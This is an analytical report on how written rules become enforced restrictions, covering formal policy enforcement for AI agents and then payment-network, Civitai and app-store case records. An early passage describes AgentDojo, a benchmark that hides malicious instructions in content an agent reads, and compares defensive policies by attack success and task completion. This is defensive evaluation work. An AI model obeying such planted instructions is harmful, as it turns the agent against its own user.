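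Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a policy against sending information to an outside recipient if the message "is influenced by untrusted input and carries sensitive data". The correct formal rule has three conditions: the message goes outside, it depends on untrusted input, and it contains sensitive data. If a translator drops the last condition, the software also blocks harmless messages. A quick coverage check would miss this error because the requirement still has a rule. Only the faithfulness check, which compares the conditions one by one, would find it. Software can also search the finished rules for contradictions and redundant entries, which may point to a mistranslation or an ambiguity in the original policy.

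The main evidence that such translations work is indirect. Palumbo and colleagues translated into formal rules the airline and retail policies of τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose policies run to hundreds of lines. They then tested three language models with and without enforcing the formal rules. With enforcement, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The gains came mostly from tasks where the software blocked something. It blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 airline combinations of task and model, and the success rate in those rose by 31 percentage points, which suggests that most of the blocked actions were real mistakes. The scores can't show whether the translation missed a rule that no task tested. The agents also had the written policy in their instructions, so they could obey a rule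 that the translation had left out.

Another test by Palumbo and colleagues shows how much the choice of formal rule can matter. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. They compared two formal policies for stopping these attacks, adding each to a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the agent. The stricter policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The other depends on whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source.

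| | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple defence only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With the stricter policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With the other policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies stop almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completes nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under the second one. A company that measured only security would have little reason to prefer the second policy.

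### Two defensible programs for one sentence

Some disagreements survive both checks. Take a company rule for its AI agent: "The agent may send a customer's file outside the company only with a manager's approval." The rule leaves open what the manager approves. It could be sharing that customer's file in general, or it could be one particular message. In Datalog, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", the two readings differ by one condition:

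Program A: `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not FileApproved(a).`

Program B: `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not MessageApproved(a).`

Program A blocks an outgoing message unless a manager has at some point approved sharing that customer's file. Program B blocks it unless a manager has approved that exact message. Suppose that on Monday a manager approves sending Ms Rivera's file to her insurer.

| The agent tries to send | Program A | Program B |
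|---|---|---|
| Ms Rivera's file to her insurer on Monday | allows | allows |
| A corrected copy to the same insurer on Thursday | allows | blocks |
| The same file to a marketing firm on Friday | allows | blocks |
| Another customer's file, with no approval | blocks | blocks |

Most managers would probably want the corrected copy to go through and the marketing firm to get nothing. If so, Program A under-enforces on Friday and Program B over-enforces on Thursday. Both can still pass the coverage and faithfulness checks, because each has a rule for the only requirement and either rule is a defensible reading of the sentence. If nearly all messages are first-time sends like Monday's, a test on typical cases won't reveal the difference either. A third program could tie approval to the combination of customer and recipient, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

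Palumbo and colleagues faced a similar choice in a system where several agents research drug safety. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it can read official drug labels, and the researchers made each approval expire at the end of the agent's session. In 15 trials the software blocked 40 attempts because the agent had no fresh approval. The strict reading did little harm there, because a blocked agent could ask for approval and try again. All 15 answers were correct, and the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59. A person whose account is blocked may wait much longer for a review.

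### Would a company's lawyers and testers catch the errors?

Escher and colleagues caution against applying their results to companies with large budgets, long schedules and standard engineering practices. They think their set-up most resembles non-profit projects and legal hackathons. The makers of the tax program TurboTax, by contrast, have had decades to refine how they work. The experiments therefore don't measure how much drift remains after a company's lawyers have reviewed the code, its engineers have tested it and its customers have complained.

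A small study suggests that legal review of code catches some errors and misses others. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for writing laws as code, reports a test in which French lawyers took a two-hour course and then read a coded section of US tax law containing a planted bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of them spotted the bug. The researchers found this very encouraging after so little training, and thought that unfamiliarity with US tax law had held the lawyers back.

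Developers may also ignore the legal advice available to them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe. Escher and colleagues note that its developers could have used standards that lawyers and state officials had presented, but chose a design that saved the government money.

Testing is better at finding coding mistakes than questionable interpretations of the law, because testers check a program against what its programmers meant it to do. Program B's programmers would test that the software blocks the agent from sending Ms Rivera's corrected file on Thursday, and the program would pass. Ms Rivera and her insurer are the most likely to object, but they may not know that a rule caused the delay. Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the discussion of the speeding experiment, drew a related lesson from copyright software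 that removes lawful videos. He said appealing should be as easy as getting something taken down.

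## Case records: payment networks

Card networks have set rules of conduct for shops for decades, and each rule passes through several companies before it affects a shop. In July 2025 two video game stores removed or hid adult games and blamed the companies that process their payments. The public record is unusually good here because several of the companies involved gave written explanations attributing the decision to others.

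### From the checkout to the card network

Suppose a customer buys a $10 game online with a Mastercard. The store, or merchant, passes the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor works with an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which collects card payments for merchants. The acquirer sends a request through Mastercard's network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment. If it approves, the money later travels back along the same chain, minus fees.

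Mastercard normally has no contract with stores. It licenses banks and holds them responsible for the merchants they bring in. Its rulebook of 3 June 2025 (Mastercard, 2025) requires these banks, called acquirers, to ensure that none of their merchants engage in certain prohibited practices. For illegal or "brand-damaging" sales, Mastercard can charge the acquirer $200,000 per merchant. The alternative is $2,500 a day, but only if the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it. At 80 days, the daily charges would also total $200,000.

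An acquirer that ignores a warning, or receives several, also risks an audit at its own expense. Mastercard can list the merchant on MATCH Pro, a database that acquirers check before taking on new merchants, so a store that has trouble with one bank can lose access to others. Visa runs a similar programme. According to *Mastercard and Visa Rules*, a guide by LegitScript, which sells merchant monitoring, both networks fine the acquiring banks.

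Banks' contracts commonly let them recover such fines further down the payment chain. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* gives Stripe's standard fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is 59 cents on a $10 game. A processor would need about 339,000 such sales to cover one $200,000 penalty, even before paying the banks and the network their share. A store that sells 10,000 of these games a year brings the processor $5,900 in fees. Under the earlier model of when to block, the processor should drop that store once it estimates the chance of a penalty at more than about 3%.

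### Rule 5.12.7 and the law

Rule 5.12.7, the rule at the centre of the dispute, covers illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard decides, in its "sole discretion", could harm its goodwill or make its trademarks look bad. The rule's examples include images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", such as those of non-consensual sexual behaviour, sexual exploitation of a minor, or bestiality. The list ends with "any other material that [Mastercard] deems unacceptable to sell" under its brand.

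US obscenity law uses similar words more narrowly. Under *Miller v. California*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision, a work is obscene only if it appeals, taken as a whole, to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mastercard's rule leaves out the first condition and mentions only artistic value, so a crude game with a serious political point could be lawful and still break the rule. Mastercard also decides alone whether a work breaks its rule, whereas courts hear both sides before applying the legal test.

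The part of the rule about illegality is also broad, because a sale must comply with the law that applies to the acquirer, the issuer, the merchant, the cardholder, the card or Mastercard itself. A game that is lawful where the store is based could therefore break the rule because of the law where the buyer lives.

### July 2025: Steam and Itch.io

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. Its developers withdrew it from Steam, the dominant store for PC games, after complaints from users, journalists and British politicians. Itch.io, a smaller store for independent games, banned it in April 2025.

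Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, then sent an open letter on 11 July to six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, asking them to stop processing payments for game platforms that host games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said it had found almost 500 other games on Steam tagged with rape or incest. As 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* points out, players assign Steam's tags, often as a joke. Collective Shout did not answer when 404 Media asked whether its team had played the games. By the group's count, 1,067 people also called or emailed payment companies, according to PC Gamer's *Australian anti-porn group claims responsibility for Steam's new censorship rules*.

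Games began to disappear from Steam around 15 July. Valve, which owns Steam, had added a line to its developer guidelines barring content that "may violate the rules and standards" of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet network providers, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content". In 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, Valve explained that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying any other game. It did not answer when 404 Media asked where developers could read the standards.

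The number of games Valve removed for this reason is uncertain. Ted Litchfield of PC Gamer counted 456 removal entries in a public database that tracks Steam, but many were duplicates, demos, add-ons or unrelated games, so the actual number must be well below that.

Itch.io went further on 23 July, when it removed every adult game, including free ones, from its search and browsing pages without warning their creators. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the store explained that Valve approves each game before sale and so knew which ones to remove. Anyone can publish on Itch.io, which has more than two million pages, and its tags are too unreliable to search by. It was also a small company with "limited ability to 'push back'", and losing PayPal would have left it unable to pay many creators. Customers could still download games they already owned.

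A few days later Itch.io published a list of themes it could no longer sell and warned that many items could be "argued either way". According to PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content*, the list included sexual content involving minors, but also incest themes and fetishes involving bodily waste, which are not necessarily illegal to depict in a drawn or animated game.

Around 1 August the store put free adult games back in its search results, but kept paid ones out while it looked for other payment processors. 404 Media reported that one developer who sells there said many trans and queer creators had relied on the site for some or all of their income.

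### Who made the decision?

On 1 August Mastercard denied responsibility, stating in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Read literally, Rule 5.12.7 contradicts the last claim, because it lets Mastercard refuse lawful sales. The claim could still describe Mastercard's practice accurately if the company had not used that power here.

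Valve replied the same day in a statement that GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reproduces in full. Valve said that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their acquiring banks and had not spoken to Valve, despite a request. According to Valve, it had told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute games that are "legal for distribution", but they rejected this argument and "specifically cited" Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

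Stripe gave Itch.io a different explanation, which Itch.io's founder relayed in GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). Stripe said it could not support sexually explicit content because of restrictions from its banking partners, although card networks generally do support such content if the merchant has registered appropriately.

Taken together, these accounts suggest that the rule became stricter at several points on its way to the developers:

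| Company | What it refused | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Illegal sales, and lawful ones that it thinks may damage its brand | Its published rule |
| Stripe's banking partners | Sexually explicit content, even where networks accept it | Stripe's message to Itch.io |
| Valve's processors | Games that Valve had defended as legal | Valve's statement |
| Valve | Games that "may violate" its payment partners' standards | Its published guideline |
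| Itch.io | At first, search listings for all adult games, including free ones | Its own posts |

The evidence is best at the two ends of the chain, where the companies published their rules. Itch.io took the widest measure, which affected even free games, although Rule 5.12.7 governs only transactions. Valve's guideline was also slightly broader than the rule, because it required developers to avoid content that might breach it.

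The middle of the chain is much less clear, because nobody outside the companies has seen what Mastercard told the acquirers, and the banks that restricted Stripe remain unnamed. Mastercard may have threatened fines over particular games, or it may have forwarded the complaints and asked whether the merchants were following the rules. If it only forwarded the complaints and asked, its denial and Valve's reply would both be true, and the banks would have interpreted the rules themselves. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal did not tell 404 Media whether they had reviewed any games. Each company that has commented also had a reason to shift responsibility to another.

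Stripe had acted on its own reading of the networks' rules before. According to the digital rights group EFF, Stripe suspended the account of a non-profit that supports an archive of erotic fiction because it believed some of the stories might violate its agreements with Visa and Mastercard. The suspension affected the entire site, although EFF considered all of the fiction constitutionally protected.

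The July removals fit one of the theory's predictions, that blocking increases after a scandal even when the rule stays the same. Rule 5.12.7 was already in the June rulebook, and Steam had sold such games for years. Steam may therefore have been under-enforcing Mastercard's contract until July, and the removals partly corrected that, though they went further than US law required.

### The case for the networks

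Mastercard's rules respond to real abuse. In April 2021 the company announced stricter content controls for adult sites to keep unauthorised and illegal material off its network (Verdeschi, 2021, *Protecting our network, protecting you*). A store that waits for a court to rule on each image does nothing for people who appear in such material without consent. A payment company can also reasonably decline to have its logo next to a game about rape, as other businesses choose what they sell.

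The networks did not ban lawful adult content in general. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* mentions two specialist processors that accept major credit cards, Verotel and CCBill, which a game developers' association had recommended as alternatives. This supports Stripe's remark that the networks accept registered adult merchants. Caitlin Roper of Collective Shout told TweakTown that losing access to rape games on popular platforms was "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights".

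Another Mastercard standard makes the campaign's reliance on tags look less careless. The adult-industry processor Segpay quotes it as saying that merchants must not "permit content search terms to give the impression" that their content shows child exploitation or non-consensual acts. A store could breach this rule because the word "rape" appeared in its search function, whatever its games contained. The rule is written for adult websites, and it is unclear whether anyone applied it to Steam.

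These arguments justify having a rule more than the way the companies applied this one. Valve asked to speak to Mastercard but could not, and developers lost sales under standards they could not look up. A specialist processor is also little immediate help to a store that needs Stripe and PayPal to pay its creators.

### Civitai and AI-generated images

Payment companies had already pushed Civitai much further. Civitai is a popular site for sharing AI image models and generating pictures. The news site 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used it to make sexual images of real people without consent, so Civitai's payment partners had good reason to be concerned.

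Civitai said payment processors gave it an ultimatum in January 2025: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." (NSFW, "not safe for work", means adult content.) 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, bodily excretions, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on images of real people.

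Civitai lost its card payments despite the changes. It announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor was leaving, and the processor then left a day early without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies regard generative AI platforms as high risk, especially if they allow adult content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It kept the new bans because other processors required them before they would begin talks.

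Civitai's and Itch.io's lists both included incest themes and bodily waste, neither of which is named in Mastercard's rule. The processors or banks behind the two sites may have used similar private lists. But Mastercard's catch-all clause could also cover both themes, so the overlap doesn't show who added them.

On 22 May Civitai removed all AI models and images that depict real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes this as a requirement for continuing talks with payment partners. The ban covered every rating, including images suitable for children, and extended to fan art of Indiana Jones because Harrison Ford played the character. Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, which US President Donald Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law required Civitai to remove non-intimate images of real people. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images published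 without consent, and the AI Act at that time required companies to label deepfakes but did not ban them.

The ban also shut down an important source of tools for abuse. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, at least for a time. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised to save them. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, 404 Media later reported finding them on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. The models stayed available even though the payment companies had cut off the site that stood to lose the most without card payments.

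Other companies also added restrictions in July. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a rival site, "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and celebrity images, also under pressure from processors. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reported that Civitai had withdrawn Stability AI's core models from its image generator because Stability AI had banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Later in 2025 Civitai launched a separate site without adult content, where customers could pay by card again.

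### How the rule caught up with AI

Stripe's terms mentioned AI well before Mastercard's rule did. In late January 2024, Stripe extended its ban on adult services to AI-generated adult content, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 of June 2025 covered "an image" without specifying how it was made.

The 2 June 2026 edition of Mastercard's rule covers images "captured from life, digitally altered, or generated by artificial intelligence", and its examples include "the unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness" (Mastercard, 2026). The 3 June 2025 edition lacked these words, so Civitai's payment partners had demanded the removal of such images at least twelve days before the published rule named them.

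The new wording is narrower than Civitai's ban in that it covers only unauthorised depictions, but it is ambiguous. Mastercard lists synthetic depictions as an example of images that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value. On one reading, an unauthorised but harmless picture of an actor breaks the rule only if it is also offensive. On another, Mastercard treats every unauthorised synthetic likeness as offensive, which would include a lot of ordinary fan art and possibly satire. A bank that could owe $200,000 has a strong reason to choose the second reading. Under either reading, the rule doesn't specify how a site should check that the person in the picture agreed.

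### When an AI agent does the shopping

Mastercard's general rules for merchants already partly determine who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing on a person's behalf. The provisions that matter most did not change between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most $150 on headphones, and it spends $190. Rule 5.13 bars merchants from submitting a payment that they know, or should know, the cardholder did not authorise. The store has valid card details and probably can't see the customer's instructions, so it has little reason to suspect anything. US credit card law treats a charge as unauthorised only if the user of the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A customer who gave the agent the card and received the headphones would probably have to pay, unless the agent's maker had promised to cover such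 mistakes.

The store is also exposed to disputes over agents' mistakes. It can't rule them out in its terms, because Rule 5.12.6 forbids merchants to make customers give up their right to dispute a charge as a condition of accepting their cards. It generally can't require extra identification as a condition either. A store that wants to turn agents away may not be able to, because merchants must accept all valid cards "when properly presented", though it is debatable whether a card presented by software meets that condition.

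Rule 5.13 also makes merchants responsible for the conduct of their "employees, agents, and representatives". Whoever drafted that phrase may well have had only people in mind, but a bank could read it to cover a store's AI sales assistant. The word "authorised" is ambiguous in the same way as the manager's "approval" in the two programs for sending customer files. A customer can authorise a purchase in general, up to a price, or for one particular item, and a card number doesn't show which.

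### Government responses and later changes

Trump signed an order on fair banking in August 2025, days after Mastercard's statement. It told federal regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in ways that could lead banks to drop customers for political reasons, and to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, their religion, or a lawful business that the bank disfavoured for political reasons. The order is a poor fit for the removals of adult games, because a bank that drops a game store to avoid a fine from Mastercard can call its reason commercial, and Rule 5.12.7 protects Mastercard's own reputation. The order had no visible effect on the rule's wording. The June 2026 edition keeps the "sole discretion" clause and the same penalties.

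The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill in the US Congress, would affect the networks more directly. It would restrict certain banks, credit unions and card networks that refuse to do business with people who comply with the law. Davidson reported in *Otaku USA Magazine* that opponents of the removals were urging their representatives to support it. In the model's terms, the bill would raise the cost of refusing a lawful customer. It would help game stores more than sites like Civitai, where an image's legality can depend on consent that nobody has checked.

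*Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, published by Corepay, a company that sells payment services, describes a Mastercard requirement that took effect on 24 July 2026. Acquiring banks must investigate a suspected scam within 72 hours and immediately cut off any merchant they find to be running one. The rule protects shoppers from fraud, but it leaves an honest merchant little time to clear its name.

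Australia's online safety rules require game stores to check that customers for adult-rated games are over 18. In September 2026, Valve's store, Steam, began to require a credit card as proof. Plunkett (2026) wrote in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults* that millions of Australians don't have one. Parreno (2026), in *Steam Uses Credit Cards For Age Verification In Australia*, noted that PlayStation, Xbox and the Epic Games Store offer easier checks, such as a face scan, and that Xbox will accept the age of a customer's Microsoft account. If those checks satisfy the law, Steam is turning away adults to whom it could legally sell.

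## Case records: app stores

Valve had to guess what its payment partners would tolerate, but Apple and Google write their own rules for the apps they distribute. Since June 2026, a Texas law has also required them to check customers' ages.

### How app review works

A developer submitting an iPhone app uploads it to Apple with a description, screenshots and answers to a content questionnaire that Apple uses to set the age rating. Software scans the upload for malware and forbidden code. A human reviewer then tries the app and compares it with Apple's guidelines. If the reviewer rejects it, Apple names the guideline the app broke, and the developer can change the app, dispute the decision with the reviewer or appeal to a separate board. Updates are reviewed too. Google also combines automated and human checks for its Play store. Both companies can later remove an app or close the developer's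 account.

The guidelines leave reviewers a lot of discretion. Apple rejects content that is "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", according to a court declaration in CCIA's *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026). CCIA is a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon.

Many AI apps send the user's photo or message to a model on the developer's server, so after the app is approved, the developer can change what it does without submitting an update.

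### Texas makes the stores check ages

The Texas legislature passed the App Store Accountability Act by large majorities in May 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed it, although Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had urged him to veto it (MacRumors, *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas*, 2026).

Under the Act, a store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to work out whether a new account holder is under 13, aged 13 to 15, aged 16 or 17, or an adult. It must link a minor's account to that of a parent or guardian and get that adult's consent for each download and purchase. Developers must rate their apps by the same age groups. The Act covers nearly every app, from AI chatbots to weather apps. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation.

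The legislature didn't say which methods are commercially reasonable, so the stores chose them:

| | What the Act requires | What the stores chose |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | A "commercially reasonable" method | Apple accepts a credit card, government ID or other methods |
| Parent's account | A link to a verified adult with legal authority over the child | Apple makes the child join a Family Sharing group |
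| Consent | A separate decision on each download or purchase | Apple turns on permission requests that parents can't turn off |
| Withdrawn consent | The store tells the developer | Apple also stops the app from opening |
| Age data | Developers can see each user's age group | Both stores built a programming interface for this |
| Major changes to an app | The store gets fresh consent for continued use | Google planned to ask, but to leave the app working if the parent refused |

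The details of Apple's system come from Apple's account rules for Texas and from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. According to Nokiamob's *Google Play Store age verification begins*, Google's age checks have included an ID, a selfie, a card or an email check, depending on the country. An email address is much weaker evidence of age than a passport, but the Act's wording does not clearly rule it out.

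Apple's version is stricter than the Act in at least two ways. It turns on some Screen Time parental controls for everyone under 18 and doesn't let parents turn them off. The Act does not mention such controls, though Apple may need some of them to carry out the consent rules. The Act also allows stores to let children download certain crisis hotline apps without parental consent, but doesn't require them to. Apple's published rules don't include this exception, so if its software follows them literally, a 16-year-old has to ask a parent before downloading one of these apps.

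Developers must build a system that uses the store's age and consent information. Only the store has that information, so in practice they need its interface. Google told developers that it does not require them to use its interface and that they must work out their own legal obligations. AppleInsider reported that Apple's interface was mandatory, but a developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Declared Age Range usage and requirements*, whether reviewers had begun to require it. Under the terms in Google's *Play Age Signals overview*, a developer who uses the age data for a prohibited purpose can have the app removed from the store.

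Parents must consent again when an update "materially changes the functionality or user experience" of an app. This is the hardest phrase to code, and both stores leave developers to decide when it applies. The federal judge who first heard the case read the Act as requiring stores to revoke a child's access after such a change, while Google planned only to pass the parent's answer to the developer. These two readings require very different software. Google published its plan while a court had suspended the law, so the plan may have changed since.

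The software may also not work as Apple describes. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a developer reported on Apple's forum that some Texas users could still refuse to share their age group, although Apple's documentation ruled this out. This may be because Apple's rules cover only accounts created in Texas since 4 June 2026. Most Texans already had an account by then.

### The arguments over the Act

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookstore check each customer's age at the door. Because the Act exempts some apps by subject, such as those for college entrance tests, he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test of whether a law violates free speech.

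The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended his order on 28 May 2026 and extended the suspension on 4 June for the length of the appeal. It thought the Act probably regulated commerce, since users give their data in exchange for "free" apps, and that Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its goals. On 6 July the Supreme Court refused to intervene, without giving reasons (Cobler and Nguyen 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. According to Swift (2026), in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*, the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman to weigh the law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones. No ruling appears to have followed by early December, so the law is still in force.

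Texas argues that the Act lets parents "review the commercial transactions" that stores and developers propose to their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026). This is the state's best point, because a child who downloads an app also accepts a contract, sometimes waiving the right to sue.

Apple's main objection is privacy. In a statement quoted by MacTech (2025), it said people would have to hand over sensitive information "even if a user simply wants to check the weather or sports scores". Apple's interface reduces this problem by giving developers an age group instead of a birth date, but Apple still needs some proof of age.

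The stores also object to the cost. CCIA's president cited an estimate that an outside company would charge $50,000 plus $1.50 per check. At that price, checking all of Texas's roughly 31 million people once would cost about $47 million, which Apple or Google could afford. The Fifth Circuit called the burden on stores and developers minimal.

Developers' complaints are mostly about ratings. Amazon's audiobook company, Audible, told the court that rating a million titles that change regularly would be impracticable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law*. CCIA's president predicted "ruinous" costs for many small developers, although his members are mostly large companies. Changing court orders also made preparation harder. Many companies had paused compliance work during the injunction, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store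 Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and the law then took effect immediately.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that Texas has "deputized" the stores as gatekeepers. The earlier model of when to block gives some reason for concern. A store's standard 30% commission on a $10 purchase is $3. If the store is certain to pay $10,000 for each violation, it should refuse a customer when it estimates the chance of a violation at more than about 0.03%. The Act sets no penalty for turning away an adult who has no ID.

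The Act weakens this incentive by protecting stores that apply "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. CCIA's president said there is no standard practice for online age checks. Apple and Google distribute nearly all phone apps in the United States, so the methods they both adopt will probably become the standard that protects them, much as employers' own procedures came to protect them in US discrimination law.

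Other states are following Texas, but their laws differ, as the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Alabama's law takes effect in January 2027, Utah's in May and Louisiana's in July. Utah leaves enforcement to private lawsuits. Alabama's attorney general can make rules on how stores verify age, so a public official there could settle the questions that Texas left to Apple and Google.

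### The stores' own rules for AI

In November 2025 Apple added AI to its privacy guidelines. An app must now disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, including "third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. European privacy law accepts several grounds besides consent for sharing data, so Apple's rule can be stricter than the law. A reviewer can easily check that a permission screen appears but can't see what the developer's server later does with the data, so review catches a forgotten screen more easily than a dishonest developer who included one.

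Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, in effect since January 2024, makes developers responsible for what their apps generate, prohibits sexual deepfakes made without consent, and requires an in-app way to report offensive output. Reporting works poorly against the worst uses, because someone making a fake nude picture of a classmate has no reason to report it, and the classmate probably doesn't have the app.

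### Counting "nudify" apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people, usually without their consent. Apple's and Google's app stores both ban them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, Apple's rules exclude "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank.

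The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group critical of large technology companies, has repeatedly found "nudify" apps in the stores anyway. In January 2026 it reported dozens in each store (*TTP Report*, 2026, released by its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability). In April it counted 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, which together had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue (Android Authority, 2026). In October its researchers used test accounts for 13-year-olds and found 135 across the two stores, at least one rated suitable for nine-year-olds (relayed by MacDailyNews, *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store*, 2026).

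The increase from 38 to 135 doesn't show that enforcement got worse, because the researchers may have searched differently or more thoroughly. Revenue estimates vary even more. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a TTP figure of $3.9 billion, about 32 times the April total. Sherman, who campaigns for the women's group UltraViolet, counts Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, as a nudify app. Including such products would explain much of the difference.

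The counts also leave out the nudify apps that reviewers rejected, a number neither store has to publish. If the stores had rejected 2,000 and missed 135, they would have missed about 6%, but if they had rejected 100, they would have missed more than half.

Apple blames "bait-and-switch" developers, who add the forbidden feature after review. US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján described the same tactic when they wrote to Apple, Google and Meta in November, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). The tactic can't explain why Apple advertised some nudify apps. 404 Media quoted the researchers as saying that Apple controls all advertising in its store and that ads for nudify apps were the top result in three of their searches, including the one for "deepfake".

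The theory predicts under-enforcement where a breach earns the enforcer money and is hard to detect. Both conditions hold to some extent here, but the money looks like a weak motive. Even at a full 30% commission, the two stores would have earned about $37 million on $122 million in sales over the apps' lifetimes, while Apple earns more than $100 billion a year from services. Neglect seems a more likely explanation than profit, unless the $3.9 billion figure is the relevant one.

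The Texas law might not help. Before a child downloads an app, the parent sees an age rating and a content description, and under the Act the developer supplies both. A parent asked to approve a photo editor rated for nine-year-olds would have little reason to refuse. The Fifth Circuit expects stores to rely on developers' information in good faith, so a store that unknowingly passed on the false rating would probably not be liable.

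### Should the stores have removed X and Grok?

In January 2026, the same three senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, after people had used Grok to make large numbers of sexual images of women and children without their consent. Sherman reported on 3 December that both stores still offered Grok.

Removal would have cut off millions of people who used the apps for ordinary purposes. The images came from a model on Musk's servers, and the company could restrict it there faster than a store could review an update. Anyone could still have used Grok through a web browser. These are reasonable arguments for leaving the apps up, but they also apply to the many small apps that have lawful uses and run their models on servers.

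Apple had another reason to be cautious about removing Grok. Musk's companies had sued it in 2025, accusing it of suppressing apps like Grok in its store, and a removal could have strengthened their case. They moved to drop the suit in September 2026, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*. In the model's terms, the lawsuit gave Apple more to lose by wrongly refusing this customer, and few small developers could afford to protect themselves this way.

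The available cases don't show whether the stores are stricter with small developers than with large ones. After the April report, Apple removed 15 apps and contacted six other developers, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026), while Grok stayed in the store. This could reflect leniency toward large developers, but some small developers apparently got a chance to fix their apps, and Grok differs from a dedicated nudify app in purpose as well as size. A fair test would compare large and small developers whose apps had the same feature, but nobody outside the companies has the records to do this.

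### What public removals can and cannot show

Removals are one of the few parts of app review that outsiders can observe, and their timing can suggest what prompted them. In July Apple removed several nudify apps after legal action accused it of allowing them, as Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. Together with the April removals, this suggests that outside pressure leads Apple to remove apps that its review missed. However, Apple says it removed 28 of the apps in TTP's October report before receiving it. Apple may have found them through its own monitoring, or someone else may have complained.

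Removals are much weaker evidence of motive. In 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after pressure from the Trump administration. According to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026), Apple maintains that the app put agents and detainees at risk. AppleInsider doubts that safety was the only reason. A sincere safety judgement or a wish to please the government would have led to the same removal, so the motive can't be determined from the public record.

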